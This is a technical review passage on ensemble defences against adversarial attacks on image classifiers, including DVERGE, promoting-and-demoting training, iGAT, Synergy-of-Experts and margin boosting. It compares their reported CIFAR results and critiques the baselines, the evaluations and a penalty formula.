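*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination as the baseline for a method that adds penalties to the loss. Three ResNet-20 models train on pictures altered to fool their average, and each has its own loss and optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. The table compares this baseline, without any penalties, with earlier methods reported in the same paper. Of these, LAFED pushes the base models' internal features apart, and FASTEN uses information from earlier in training to improve the training data.

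| Method | Attack target | Optimiser | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | ensemble | shared | 84.19 | 45.98 |
| GAL | ensemble | shared | 79.64 | 42.56 |
| TRS | ensemble | shared | 80.38 | 45.74 |
| DVERGE | each model | separate | 85.38 | 48.72 |
| LAFED | each model | separate | 86.94 | 49.24 |
| FASTEN | each model | separate | 81.21 | 51.44 |
| Baseline | ensemble | separate | 85.51 | 56.36 |

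The baseline is almost five points more robust than FASTEN, the best of the earlier methods, and only LAFED has higher clean accuracy. If these figures hold up, much of the work on elaborate ensemble losses used an undertrained baseline for comparison.

Li and colleagues argue that a shared optimiser prevents the base models from learning from their own losses and creates conflicts between them. Sharing an optimiser can't do this by itself, because the usual ones, SGD and Adam, update each parameter using only that parameter's gradient. If the total loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each model, the gradient for model A's parameters comes only from model A's loss. One shared optimiser would then make the same updates as three separate ones with the same settings.

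Conflicts between models arise when the total loss includes a term that depends on several of them at once, such as a loss on their averaged output or a diversity penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which introduced ADP, combines a sum of cross-entropy losses, which keeps each model accurate, with a penalty that depends on all the models' predictions. An update can then make one model's predictions worse if that lowers the penalty enough. Separate optimisers are useful in practice because they let each model have its own learning rate and let the models take turns to update.

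The table doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the three methods with a shared optimiser used Adam for 150 epochs and the others used SGD for 120. Comparing DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN with the baseline is fairer because they used the same optimiser settings, but they differ from it in much more than the attack target.

A better reason for caution is that *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also trained three ResNet-20 models on attacks against the whole ensemble, but got 77.2% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD, both about eight points below Li and colleagues' baseline. Its PGD test was harsher, with 50 steps and five random starts, but that can't explain the lower clean accuracy. The details of training seem to matter at least as much here as the attack target. Li and colleagues also give no AutoAttack result for the baseline. Their full method scores 7.5 points lower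 under AutoAttack than under PGD, and a similar drop would put the baseline at about 49%, just above FASTEN's 47.71%.

### How DVERGE trains models on one another's weaknesses

Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that ordinary networks rely on the same fragile patterns and so fail together. DVERGE, a form of cross-training, addresses this by letting each base model keep some of these patterns while training the models to rely on different ones.

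It works as follows:

1. Train all the base models on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each epoch, choose one of the networks' layers, l, at random.
3. Draw a batch of target pictures x and a separate batch of source pictures x_s with labels y_s.
4. For each base model j, alter each source picture, within a budget, until layer l responds to it as much as possible like it responds to the target picture.
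5. Train every other base model to give the altered picture its source label, and repeat from step 3 with the next batch.

The fourth step is called feature distillation. In symbols, the altered picture is

$$x'_j = \underset{z}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \left\| h^j_l(z) - h^j_l(x) \right\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where hʲ with subscript l is the output of layer l in model j. The search uses ten steps of PGD with momentum. The loss for base model i is then the cross-training loss with these pictures:

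$$\sum_{j\neq i}\ell\left(h^i(x'_j), y_s\right)$$

Suppose the source image is a ship and the target image is a dog. The altered source still looks like a ship, but it produces much the same internal response in model A as the dog does, so A will probably classify it as a dog. Models B and C then train to classify it as a ship. They can do so without relying on the pattern that misled A, even if they rely on some other fragile pattern. A does not train on this image and remains vulnerable to the pattern that misled it.

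Yang and colleagues first considered training B and C to avoid the answer "dog" by maximising their loss on it. That loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Training them to answer "ship" instead provides a definite target. It also removes the need for a separate loss on clean images, because the altered images stay close to clean ones.

The method nearly eliminates transfer between the models in an ensemble of three ResNet-20s. Of the adversarial examples that fooled one model, only 3% to 6% fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. The method is less dependable in larger ensembles. When five models were trained with the same distillation budget of 0.07, 79% of the examples made against the second model also fooled the fourth. Yang and colleagues did not explain this and used a budget of 0.05 for ensembles of five and eight models.

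The accuracy tests used 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, and the results are averages over three training runs. The black-box attacker used ordinarily trained ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and the defence was scored as correct on an image only if it classified all 30 correctly. The white-box attacker used 50-step PGD. In the table, "adversarial training" means training on ensemble attacks without DVERGE.

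| Training | Models | Clean (%) | Black-box (%) | White-box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 93.9 | 0 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 2.2 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 48.2 |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 48.9 |
| Both | 3 | 81.4 | 75.3 | 44.1 |
| Both | 8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 40.8 |

DVERGE alone lowers clean accuracy by only about three points and gives substantial protection against transferred examples, but almost none against an attacker who has access to the models. The black-box figures also depend on what the attacker knows. The eight-model ensemble's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the attacker also used DVERGE to build the substitute models.

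Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raises the ensemble's clean accuracy but lowers its robust accuracy. With three models, the ensemble gains 4.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.1 points under white-box attack. With eight, it gains 5.6 and loses 8.1. At a smaller test budget of 0.01, however, the combination is better on both measures, and the eight-model version has 72.3% white-box accuracy against 70.9% for adversarial training alone. Adding DVERGE therefore looks better if the builder expects weak attacks.

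White-box accuracy falls as the combined ensemble grows, which looks odd for an ensemble but has a simple cause. The loss for each base model is

$$\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\ell\left(h^i(x'_j), y_s\right) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ell\left(h^i(x_s+\delta), y_s\right)$$

and the sum has two terms in an ensemble of three but seven in an ensemble of eight. Yang and colleagues kept λ at 1, so the DVERGE part carried more weight in the larger ensemble. When they lowered λ to 0.5 for eight models, clean accuracy fell and robustness to larger attacks rose. Dividing λ by the number of other models would keep the balance roughly constant as the ensemble grows.

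The second term in this loss uses a separate attack on each base model, whereas the plain adversarial training in the table used attacks on the whole ensemble. Yang and colleagues say that each method was most robust with the type of attack they chose for it, so the best target seems to depend on the rest of the loss. Training time hardly affects the choice between DVERGE and adversarial training, since training three models on one graphics card took 10.5 hours with DVERGE and 11.5 hours with adversarial training.

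### Promoting correct answers and demoting wrong ones

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, combine separate attacks with a selective kind of cross-training. They start with all the pictures that an attacker can reach from a clean picture x within the budget. For a given model, the secure set contains the reachable pictures that the model classifies correctly, and the insecure set contains the rest. Two models divide the reachable pictures into four regions:

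| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 right** | S₁₁ | S₁₀ |
| **Model 1 wrong** | S₀₁ | S₀₀ |

In S₁₁ the average of the two models is always right, because if both give the true class a higher probability than any other, so does their average. Every picture the ensemble misclassifies is therefore in one of the other three regions. In S₁₀ and S₀₁, the result depends on which model is more confident. In S₀₀ the ensemble is usually wrong, but it can be right. For example, if one model gives dog, cat and frog probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for a picture of a dog, and the other gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly picks "dog".

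Bui and colleagues want training to move adversarial examples from S₀₀ into S₁₀ or S₀₁, and from there into S₁₁. Each model always learns to classify the examples made against itself. What it does with an example made against the other model depends on how well it already handles it. If it is right, training reinforces the right answer, which they call promoting. If it is wrong, training pushes it towards equal probabilities for all classes, which they call demoting. For model 1 the loss is

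$$\begin{aligned}
&\ell\left(h^1(x), y\right) + \ell\left(h^1(\tilde{x}^1), y\right)\\
&\quad + \lambda_{p}\, q\, \ell\left(h^1(\tilde{x}^2), y\right) - \lambda_{d}\,(1-q)\, H\left(h^1(\tilde{x}^2)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

Here q is the probability that model 1 gives the true class on the example made against model 2, and H is the entropy of its prediction on that example. Training treats q as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce the loss by adjusting q. With both weights at 1 and q = 0.9, the promoting term is multiplied by 0.9 and the demoting term by 0.1. At q = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.8. With more than two models, each model's loss averages these two terms over all the other models.

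Training a model to be unsure, even when it could learn the right answer, is meant to stop it from outvoting a model that is right. Suppose model 2 gives dog, cat and frog probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on an altered image of a dog, while model 1 gives them 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05. The averages are 0.575 for cat and 0.35 for dog, so the ensemble predicts "cat". If model 1 gave each class a third instead, the averages would be 0.47 for dog and 0.32 for cat, and the ensemble would predict "dog".

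With both weights at 1, which Bui and colleagues call the robustness mode, three ResNet-20 models reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 20.8% under AutoAttack. Plain training of the ensemble as one model gave 86.1% and 18.4%. The gain under AutoAttack is small, 24 of the 1,000 images tested, and clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower. Both ensembles scored more than twice as high under PGD, at 48.6% and 43.8% respectively.

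The gains are clearer with small convolutional networks of an older design, for which Bui and colleagues also report separate attacks without any promoting or demoting:

| Training | Models | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble as one model | 2 | 76.0 | 39.7 | 25.0 |
| Separate attacks only | 2 | 75.8 | 43.4 | 29.2 |
| Robustness mode | 2 | 76.0 | 44.7 | 29.9 |
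| Ensemble as one model | 3 | 76.7 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| Separate attacks only | 3 | 76.4 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| Robustness mode | 3 | 75.7 | 46.8 | 31.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the separate attacks. Promoting and demoting add 1.3 to 2.3 points under PGD but less than one point under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.01, they add nothing under AutoAttack. Ensembles of three models had 26.1% accuracy with separate attacks alone and 25.9% in robustness mode, compared with 15.8% for plain ensemble training. The full method also takes about 1.7 times as long per epoch as plain ensemble training.

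Grefenstette and colleagues found the opposite, that training the ensemble as one model beat separate training by five points. The two experiments used networks of very different sizes, and neither changed the attack target while keeping the loss the same. Anyone building an ensemble will likely need to try both targets on their own networks.

### The detection mode

The second setting turns promoting off and raises the demoting weight to 5. Clean accuracy rises sharply, to 91.6% with three ResNet-20 models. Each base model still learns to classify the examples made against itself, but when it handles an example made against another model badly, the heavier demoting term pushes it towards equal probabilities for all classes. The models therefore make confident predictions on clean pictures but assign nearly equal probabilities on many altered ones, so the ensemble relies on a detector that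 rejects any picture whose prediction has entropy above a threshold.

Without the detector, almost no robustness remains. Two of the small convolutional networks in this mode had 86.0% clean accuracy and 0.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. With promoting off, raising the demoting weight from 1 to 2 was enough to increase clean accuracy from 76.6% to 83.2% and cut AutoAttack accuracy from 29.8% to 1.6%.

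Bui and colleagues tested the detector on PGD and two similar attacks, one of which adds momentum. Even at a budget of 1/255, where the altered pictures are hardest to tell from clean ones, it scored 93.4%, which is the chance that a random adversarial example has higher entropy than a random clean picture. But all three attacks are designed only to cause a wrong answer. Bui and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector and looks for changes that make the ensemble confidently wrong.

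They also don't report a threshold or how many clean pictures the detector would reject. The 91.6% is therefore the accuracy when the ensemble classifies every picture, and its accuracy in use would depend on how many clean pictures it rejected.

### Why low transfer is not enough

Bui and colleagues also measured how often pairs of small convolutional networks fail together. The three middle columns give the share of test pictures that both models, only one model, or neither model classified correctly after a 20-step PGD attack on the ensemble.

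| Training | Each model under its own attack (%) | Both right (%) | One right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Ensemble right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble as one model | 31.1 and 33.2 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 40.7 |
| ADP | 31.0 and 33.1 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Separate attacks only | 40.3 and 40.5 | 36.1 | 13.7 | 50.3 | 43.3 |
| Robustness mode | 41.7 and 41.4 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 49.5 | 45.5 |

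Attacks transfer least between the models of the ensemble in the first row, yet that ensemble is the least robust of the four. According to the reported figures, an attack on one of its models leaves the other with about 65% accuracy on average, compared with 58% in robustness mode.

Low transfer helps a little, since both models fail on 46.0% of pictures, compared with 49.5% in the robustness mode. But only one model is right on another 30.0%, and the ensemble classifies just over half of those correctly (16.7% of all pictures). The robustness mode has far fewer pictures that only one model gets right and far more that both get right, which adds more to its accuracy than the extra joint failures take away. Deng and Mu likewise warn that diversity can leave some base models vulnerable to attacks that the others are too weak to correct.

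DVERGE is a more extreme case, because its three models share hardly any adversarial examples, yet the ensemble keeps only 2.2% accuracy under white-box attack at a budget of 0.03. A white-box attacker can use the gradient of the combined output to find one change that fools every model, even if attacks on one model don't transfer to the others. Suppose one model uses only the top half of a picture and another uses only the bottom half. An attack on one never transfers to the other, but the budget applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel in both halves by the full amount and fool both models. Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble cannot be secure against white-box attacks unless its base models withstand direct attacks.

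## Assigning each adversarial example to a base model

An attack on the whole ensemble produces one altered version of each picture, and plain ensemble training then trains every base model on it. A distributing rule instead assigns each altered picture to a base model. It isn't obvious which model to choose, because the one that does worst on a picture has the most to learn from it, but the one that does best may need only a small update to get it right.

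Deng and Mu assign each adversarial example to the base model that does best on it. Their method, iGAT (interactive global adversarial training), supplements existing ensemble defences such as ADP and DVERGE.

### How iGAT works

The method has five steps:

1. Train the base models with an existing ensemble defence, or load models that someone has already trained this way.
2. Run PGD against the combined output to get an altered version of each picture in the batch.
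3. For each altered picture, rank the base models by the probability they give the true class.
4. Use the ranking to pick one base model that will train on the picture.
5. Update the base models with the loss below, and return to step 2 with the next batch.

The loss has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}_{X}\left[L_E(x,y)\right] + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{X}^i}\left[\ell\left(h^i(\tilde{x}), y\right)\right]\\
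&\quad + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{X\cup\tilde{X}}\left[L_R(x,y)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Here X is the set of original pictures, X̃ is the set of altered ones, and X̃ⁱ is the subset of X̃ assigned to base model i. The first term is the loss of the original defence, including any diversity penalty, so every base model keeps training as before. The second term is the cross-entropy loss of each base model on the altered pictures assigned to it. The third term, L_R, penalises the ensemble's mistakes on both original and altered pictures. Setting α and β to zero gives the original defence.

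Deng and Mu found the weights by grid search, trying combinations of values from a list. They chose α = 5 and β = 10 for ADP, DVERGE and CLDL, and α = 0.25 and β = 0.5 for SoE, whose loss has a different scale. They say minor adjustments have little effect but give no figures.

The second part of the loss averages over each model's share of the batch separately, so each picture counts more for a model that receives fewer of them. If one model receives 16 pictures and another receives 64, each picture counts four times as much for the first model as for the second.

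The distributing rule saves little computation. On 1,000 training images, iGAT took 5.42 seconds with it and 5.63 seconds without it, a saving of about 4%. Most of the computation goes into the attack, which has to run all the base models at every step. The rule reduces only the training passes afterwards, from eight to one per image in an ensemble of eight.

Deng and Mu also report that ADP needed 691 epochs and the iGAT version 163, and they conclude that iGAT trains faster. But iGAT starts from an already trained ensemble. If the 163 epochs are in addition to the 691, as the description of the method suggests, the total is 854, 24% more than for ADP alone.

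### The hard rule and the soft rule

The hard rule gives an altered picture to the base model with the highest probability for the true class. In symbols, model i receives the picture if

$$h^i_y(\tilde{x}) > \max_{j\neq i} h^j_y(\tilde{x})$$

Suppose models A, B and C give "dog" probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.10 on an altered picture of a dog. The hard rule always assigns the picture to B. If A's probability rose to 0.46, the rule would assign it to A instead, so a tiny difference between models can determine which one gets the picture.

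The soft rule makes the choice partly random. It gives the picture to the model of rank r (1 for the best) with probability

$$p = \frac{2^{N-r}}{2^N - 1}$$

so each rank is half as likely to win as the one above it. With three models the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In the example, B gets the picture with probability 0.57, A with 0.29 and C with 0.14. To make the draw, the program divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths and picks a random number. If A's interval runs from 0 to 0.29 and B's from 0.29 to 0.86, a draw of 0.65 sends the picture to B.

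With eight models, the best gets the picture with probability 128/255, or just over a half. The second gets it about a quarter of the time, and the last gets it once in 255 draws. Adding more models hardly changes the best model's share, which approaches one half. In a batch of 512 pictures, a model that ranked last on all of them would receive about two.

The draw depends only on the order of the probabilities, so 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01 lead to the same draw as 0.35, 0.34 and 0.33, although one model is far ahead in the first case and the models are nearly tied in the second.

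Deng and Mu justify favouring the best model with a theorem they prove, which assumes that the base models are confidently right on a fair share of difficult pictures. A simpler argument also supports this choice. If a model gives the true class a probability p, a small rise in its raw score for that class raises p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 for B and 0.09 for C, so the same small rise in score moves the ensemble's average nearly three times as far when it happens in B. The factor shrinks again above p = 0.5, but when a picture defeats an ensemble, it is rare for any of the models to give the right answer a probability that high.

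Deng and Mu measured the average probability that the best base model gave the true class on adversarial examples that the ensemble got wrong. After iGAT, it rose from 0.264 to 0.291 with ADP, from 0.231 to 0.240 with DVERGE, and from 0.235 to 0.241 with CLDL. These increases are small, but the examples that still fool an improved ensemble are probably harder, which would hold the average down.

### The penalty on the worst mistake

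The distributing rule builds up the strongest model on each picture. The penalty is meant for the weakest. Deng and Mu print it as

$$L_R(x,y) = -\,\delta\,\log\left(1 - \max_{c}\max_{j} h^j_c(x)\right)$$

where c runs over the classes and j over the base models, and δ is 1 if the ensemble classifies the picture wrongly and 0 if it is right. Suppose the ensemble is wrong and the highest probability that any model gives any class is 0.6. The penalty is then −log 0.4, or 0.92. At 0.9 it is 2.30 and at 0.99 it is 4.61, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Because of the maximum, the gradient reaches only one model for each picture.

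The formula has a flaw when the ensemble averages its outputs. The maximum runs over all classes, including the true one. Take another altered picture of a dog:

| | Dog (true) | Cat | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The ensemble predicts "cat", so the penalty applies. The largest single probability is model A's 0.7 for "dog", the correct class. The penalty is then −log 0.3, or 1.20, and training reduces it by lowering A's probability for "dog". If the maximum ran only over wrong classes, it would be the 0.6 for "cat". The penalty would be 0.92, and training would lower B's or C's probability for "cat".

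This can't happen with the maximum combiner. If the largest probability of all belongs to the true class, that combiner predicts the true class, and δ is zero.

The flaw would matter because the distributing rule favours A. The percentages here assume the weights of 5 and 10 and a batch of 512 clean and 512 altered pictures, with the altered ones split equally among the models. With three models, if A receives this picture, the second part of the loss pushes up its probability for "dog", and the printed penalty would cancel about 78% of that push. With eight models, the penalty would cancel about 29%, because each model receives fewer altered pictures and so gives each one more weight. If the draw sends the picture to another model instead, the second part of the loss does nothing to hold A's probability up.

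Deng and Mu almost certainly meant the maximum to cover only wrong classes. They describe the target as the most incorrectly predicted class of the most erroneous base model, and their conference slides describe the term as penalising "the most incorrect prediction". To check the effect of the penalty, they also measured the highest probability that a base model gives to any wrong class. On altered pictures, the average fell from 0.390 to 0.323 with ADP, from 0.476 to 0.396 with DVERGE and from 0.320 to 0.281 with CLDL. An implementation that uses the average combiner should leave the true class out of the maximum.

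### How much the rule and the penalty add

Deng and Mu ran an ablation, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time, to find out which parts matter. They started from ADP on CIFAR-10 with the average combiner. The opposite rule in the table sends each picture to the model that assigns the lowest probability to the true class, and the random rule gives every model the same chance of receiving it.

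| Version | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADP before iGAT | 82.14 | 39.63 |
| Opposite rule, with penalty | 82.45 | 41.31 |
| Random rule, with penalty | 83.05 | 42.60 |
| Hard rule, with penalty | 83.51 | 44.21 |
| Soft rule, no penalty | 83.45 | 42.32 |
| Soft rule, with penalty (full iGAT) | 84.96 | 46.25 |

The full method gains 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 6.6 points under PGD over plain ADP. When examples are assigned to base models at random, the ensemble still gains 0.9 and 3.0 points, which must come from the penalty, the extra adversarial examples and the longer training. Replacing random assignment with the soft rule adds another 1.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 under PGD. The rule therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain in clean accuracy and slightly over half of the gain under PGD.

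Even the opposite of the rule Deng and Mu recommend improves the ensemble slightly over plain ADP, so a gain over plain ADP doesn't prove that a rule is good.

Removing the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and accuracy under PGD by 3.9, about as much as replacing the rule with random assignment. The two losses can't simply be added, because that would put random assignment without the penalty at 38.7% under PGD, lower than ADP before any of the extra training. The rule and the penalty probably reinforce each other, with the rule raising the strongest model's confidence in the right answer and the penalty keeping weaker models from outvoting it.

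Testing the random rule without the penalty would have settled this, but Deng and Mu did not do so. They also did not train ADP for another 163 epochs with its own loss and the new learning rates, so we can't separate the effect of longer training from that of the new adversarial examples in the ablation.

The soft rule beats the hard rule by 1.5 points on clean accuracy and 2.0 points under PGD. This comparison would matter most to readers who already accept the general idea. Deng and Mu attribute the difference to the hard rule's sensitivity to errors. The soft rule also trains each model on a wider range of images, which could help on its own.

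These results all come from one base method, one image dataset and one attack, PGD. The figures are averages over five runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. The reliance on PGD is the weakest part of the evidence, because an ensemble's ranking can change under AutoAttack, and the paper reports no AutoAttack results for the ablated versions.

### Results with four ensemble defences

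The improvement of up to 17% given in the abstract of Deng and Mu's paper is relative. ADP's accuracy under PGD rose from 39.63% to 46.27%, which is 6.64 percentage points, or a relative gain of 16.75%. The next table gives the changes in percentage points for ensembles of eight ResNet-20 models with the average combiner and a budget of 8/255.

| Images | Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
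| CIFAR-10 | ADP | +2.82 | +6.64 | +4.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | DVERGE | +0.36 | +1.14 | +0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLDL | +0.90 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | SoE | −1.14 | +2.04 | +1.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | ADP | −0.29 | +1.26 | +0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | DVERGE | +0.05 | +3.16 | +1.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLDL | +1.54 | +0.31 | −1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | SoE | +0.59 | +1.35 | +0.26 |

iGAT raises both clean and AutoAttack accuracy in five of the eight cases. It raises AutoAttack accuracy but lowers clean accuracy for SoE on CIFAR-10 and ADP on CIFAR-100, and does the reverse for CLDL on CIFAR-100.

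iGAT's gain with ADP on CIFAR-10 is an outlier. Without it, the average gain is 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.4 under AutoAttack, small enough for differences between training runs to matter. The ablation therefore studied the one case where iGAT worked exceptionally well, and its results may not carry over to the other seven. Deng and Mu suggest that ADP leaves each base model good at only some of the classes and that the new adversarial examples partly correct this.

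Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, iGAT raises ADP's robust accuracy by 4.1 to 5.2 points at every budget from 2/255 to 10/255. With SoE on CIFAR-100, iGAT lowers robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 2/255, from 46.55% to 45.72%, and by smaller amounts at 4/255 and 6/255, but raises it slightly at 8/255 and 10/255. If the expected attacks are weak, it is therefore better not to apply iGAT to SoE on CIFAR-100.

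Black-box attacks give a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, ADP gains 6.0 points and SoE loses 1.8 under SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient from up to 500 queries.

With the maximum combiner, AutoAttack accuracy rises in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 2.1 points, and clean accuracy rises in seven. But the choice of combiner matters more than iGAT does. The improved ADP ensemble on CIFAR-10 has 40.36% robust accuracy with the average and 29.83% with the maximum, a difference more than twice iGAT's gain.

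Deng and Mu also compare the improved ADP ensemble with a single ResNet-18 after standard adversarial training. The single network had 81.23% clean accuracy and 38.33% accuracy under PGD, while the ensemble had 84.95% and 46.25% with about a fifth of the storage. The baseline is too weak for the comparison to be very informative. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 with 80.24% clean accuracy and 51.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is usually a stronger attack than PGD.

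iGAT also has not reached the robust accuracy of simpler training on networks of the same size. Huang and colleagues' eight ResNet-20 models trained with TRADES had 78.0% clean accuracy and 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best iGAT ensemble is seven points better on clean images and ten points worse under attack. Without the full trade-off curve for either method, we can't say which is better, but someone who mainly wants robustness would not choose iGAT on ADP based on these numbers.

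### Synergy-of-Experts: weighting the models by their loss

SoE, the defence that gained robustness but lost clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test, has its own rule for assigning adversarial examples to base models. *Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a majority vote needs more than half of the base models to be right, so several of them must learn to handle the same attacks. If the ensemble could always pick a model that is right, one correct model would be enough for each attack, and the others could use their capacity for different attacks.

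Their appendix illustrates this with four clusters of points at the corners of a square, where opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates the labels, and averaging two linear scores gives another linear score. Two linear models can still solve the problem if each handles some of the clusters and a selector assigns each point to the right model.

In training, each altered picture should go to the model with the lowest loss on it. Selecting that model outright could leave the others untrained, so Cui and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum:

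$$-\sigma\,\ln\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\frac{\ell_j}{\sigma}\right)$$

where ℓⱼ is the loss of model j on the picture and σ is a positive number that the builder chooses. Every model trains on every picture, but its gradient gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\ell_j/\sigma)}{\sum_k \exp(-\ell_k/\sigma)}$$

Suppose three models have losses of 0.5, 1 and 2, and σ is 0.5. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A smaller σ concentrates the weight on the model with the lowest loss, and a larger σ spreads it more evenly. The table lists these weights beside the iGAT probabilities for the same three models.

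| Rule | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGAT, hard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| iGAT, soft | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Soft minimum, σ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Soft minimum, σ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Soft minimum, σ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Soft minimum, σ = 5 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Unlike the soft rule in iGAT, the soft minimum accounts for how much the models' probabilities for the true class differ. If these probabilities are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.33, the weights at σ = 0.5 are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, while iGAT would still favour the first model over the last by four to one.

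When σ = 1 and the losses are cross-entropies, the sum inside the logarithm is the sum of the true-class probabilities, or N times their average. The soft minimum then equals the loss of the averaged output minus the constant ln N, so training on it is the same as training with one shared loss. Grefenstette and colleagues trained with a shared loss and ended up with some surprisingly weak individual networks. Values of σ below 1 favour the strongest model even more.

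Yet SoE's base models had similar clean accuracy in the one case for which *Appendix of Synergy-of-experts* (2022) gives figures. At a budget of 0.02, the three models scored 83.9%, 84.2% and 83.9%, against 85.6% for the ensemble. This is probably because PGD attacks each base model separately in the first phase of training. An image altered to fool model A raises A's loss most, so B or C tends to have the lowest loss and get most of the weight, which spreads training across the models.

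After training, the ensemble has to choose the best base model for each input without seeing the label. Each base model therefore has a second output, a single number trained to predict the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The ensemble uses the prediction from the model with the highest number. The second output comes from one added layer with 128 parameters, which Cui and colleagues kept simple to make it harder for attackers to manipulate.

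A second phase of training attacks the ensemble as a whole. At each attack step, PGD targets the model the selector currently picks, so the target can change between steps. This finds images that fool all the models, though they are not the worst case for any one of them. In tests with transferred examples, leaving out this phase made little difference at perturbation budgets below 0.04 but clearly lowered robustness at larger ones. The whole training took 7 hours 23 minutes for 100 epochs, compared with 6 hours 35 minutes for ADP and 11 hours 40 minutes for DVERGE.

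Cui and colleagues trained a separate ensemble for each budget and tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50-step PGD. For SoE, they also designed attacks that target the selector as well as the predictions, and the table uses the stronger of these. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Budget | SoE | ADP | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88.8 / 70.9 | 89.0 / 67.7 | 85.4 / 67.3 |
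| 0.03 | 80.2 / 45.6 | 85.4 / 40.8 | 79.7 / 41.1 |
| 0.05 | 79.1 / 28.9 | 76.0 / 25.8 | 76.7 / 22.5 |
| 0.07 | 74.1 / 21.8 | 63.0 / 20.3 | 75.3 / 10.0 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, SoE is 4.8 points more robust than ADP but 5.2 points less accurate on clean images, so it doesn't clearly improve the trade-off. At 0.05 and 0.07, it beats ADP on both measures. Cui and colleagues argue that larger budgets require more capacity than a small network has, which makes dividing the work among the base models more useful.

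At a budget of 0.07, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced SoE's accuracy to 18.0% (with a spread of 1.5 points), compared with 21.8% under the best gradient attack. An attacker with the gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so the gradient attacks probably missed some adversarial examples. ADP kept 21.3% under Square Attack, so SoE no longer leads at this budget.

Deng and Mu measured SoE about three points below ADP under AutoAttack at the usual budget. But they combined the outputs by taking the average or the maximum instead of using the selector SoE was designed to use.

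### Margin boosting: training each new model on the ensemble's mistakes

Boosting builds an ensemble one model at a time, with each new model concentrating on the cases that the earlier ones get wrong. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts this older method to adversarial attacks.

An ensemble's margin on a picture is the share of base models that vote for the true class minus the largest share that votes for any other class. If three of five models vote for "dog" and two vote for "cat", the margin on a picture of a dog is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the margin is positive, the ensemble is right. Zhang and colleagues look for the ensemble that maximizes the smallest margin over all training pictures and all changes within the budget.

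Their algorithm, MRBoost, treats this as a game between a learner, who adds models, and an adversary, who picks the training examples. An example here is a combination of a picture, a wrong class and a change to the picture. Each earlier model adds 1 to the example's score if it predicts that wrong class, subtracts 1 if it predicts the true class and adds nothing if it predicts a third class. The new model then trains on examples in proportion to

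$$\exp\left(\eta \times \text{score}\right)$$

where η sets how strongly training concentrates on failures. Suppose there are three models so far and η = 0.2. An altered picture that sends all three to the wrong class has a score of 3 and a weight of 1.82. One that all three classify correctly has a score of −3 and a weight of 0.55. The first is 3.3 times as likely to appear in training.

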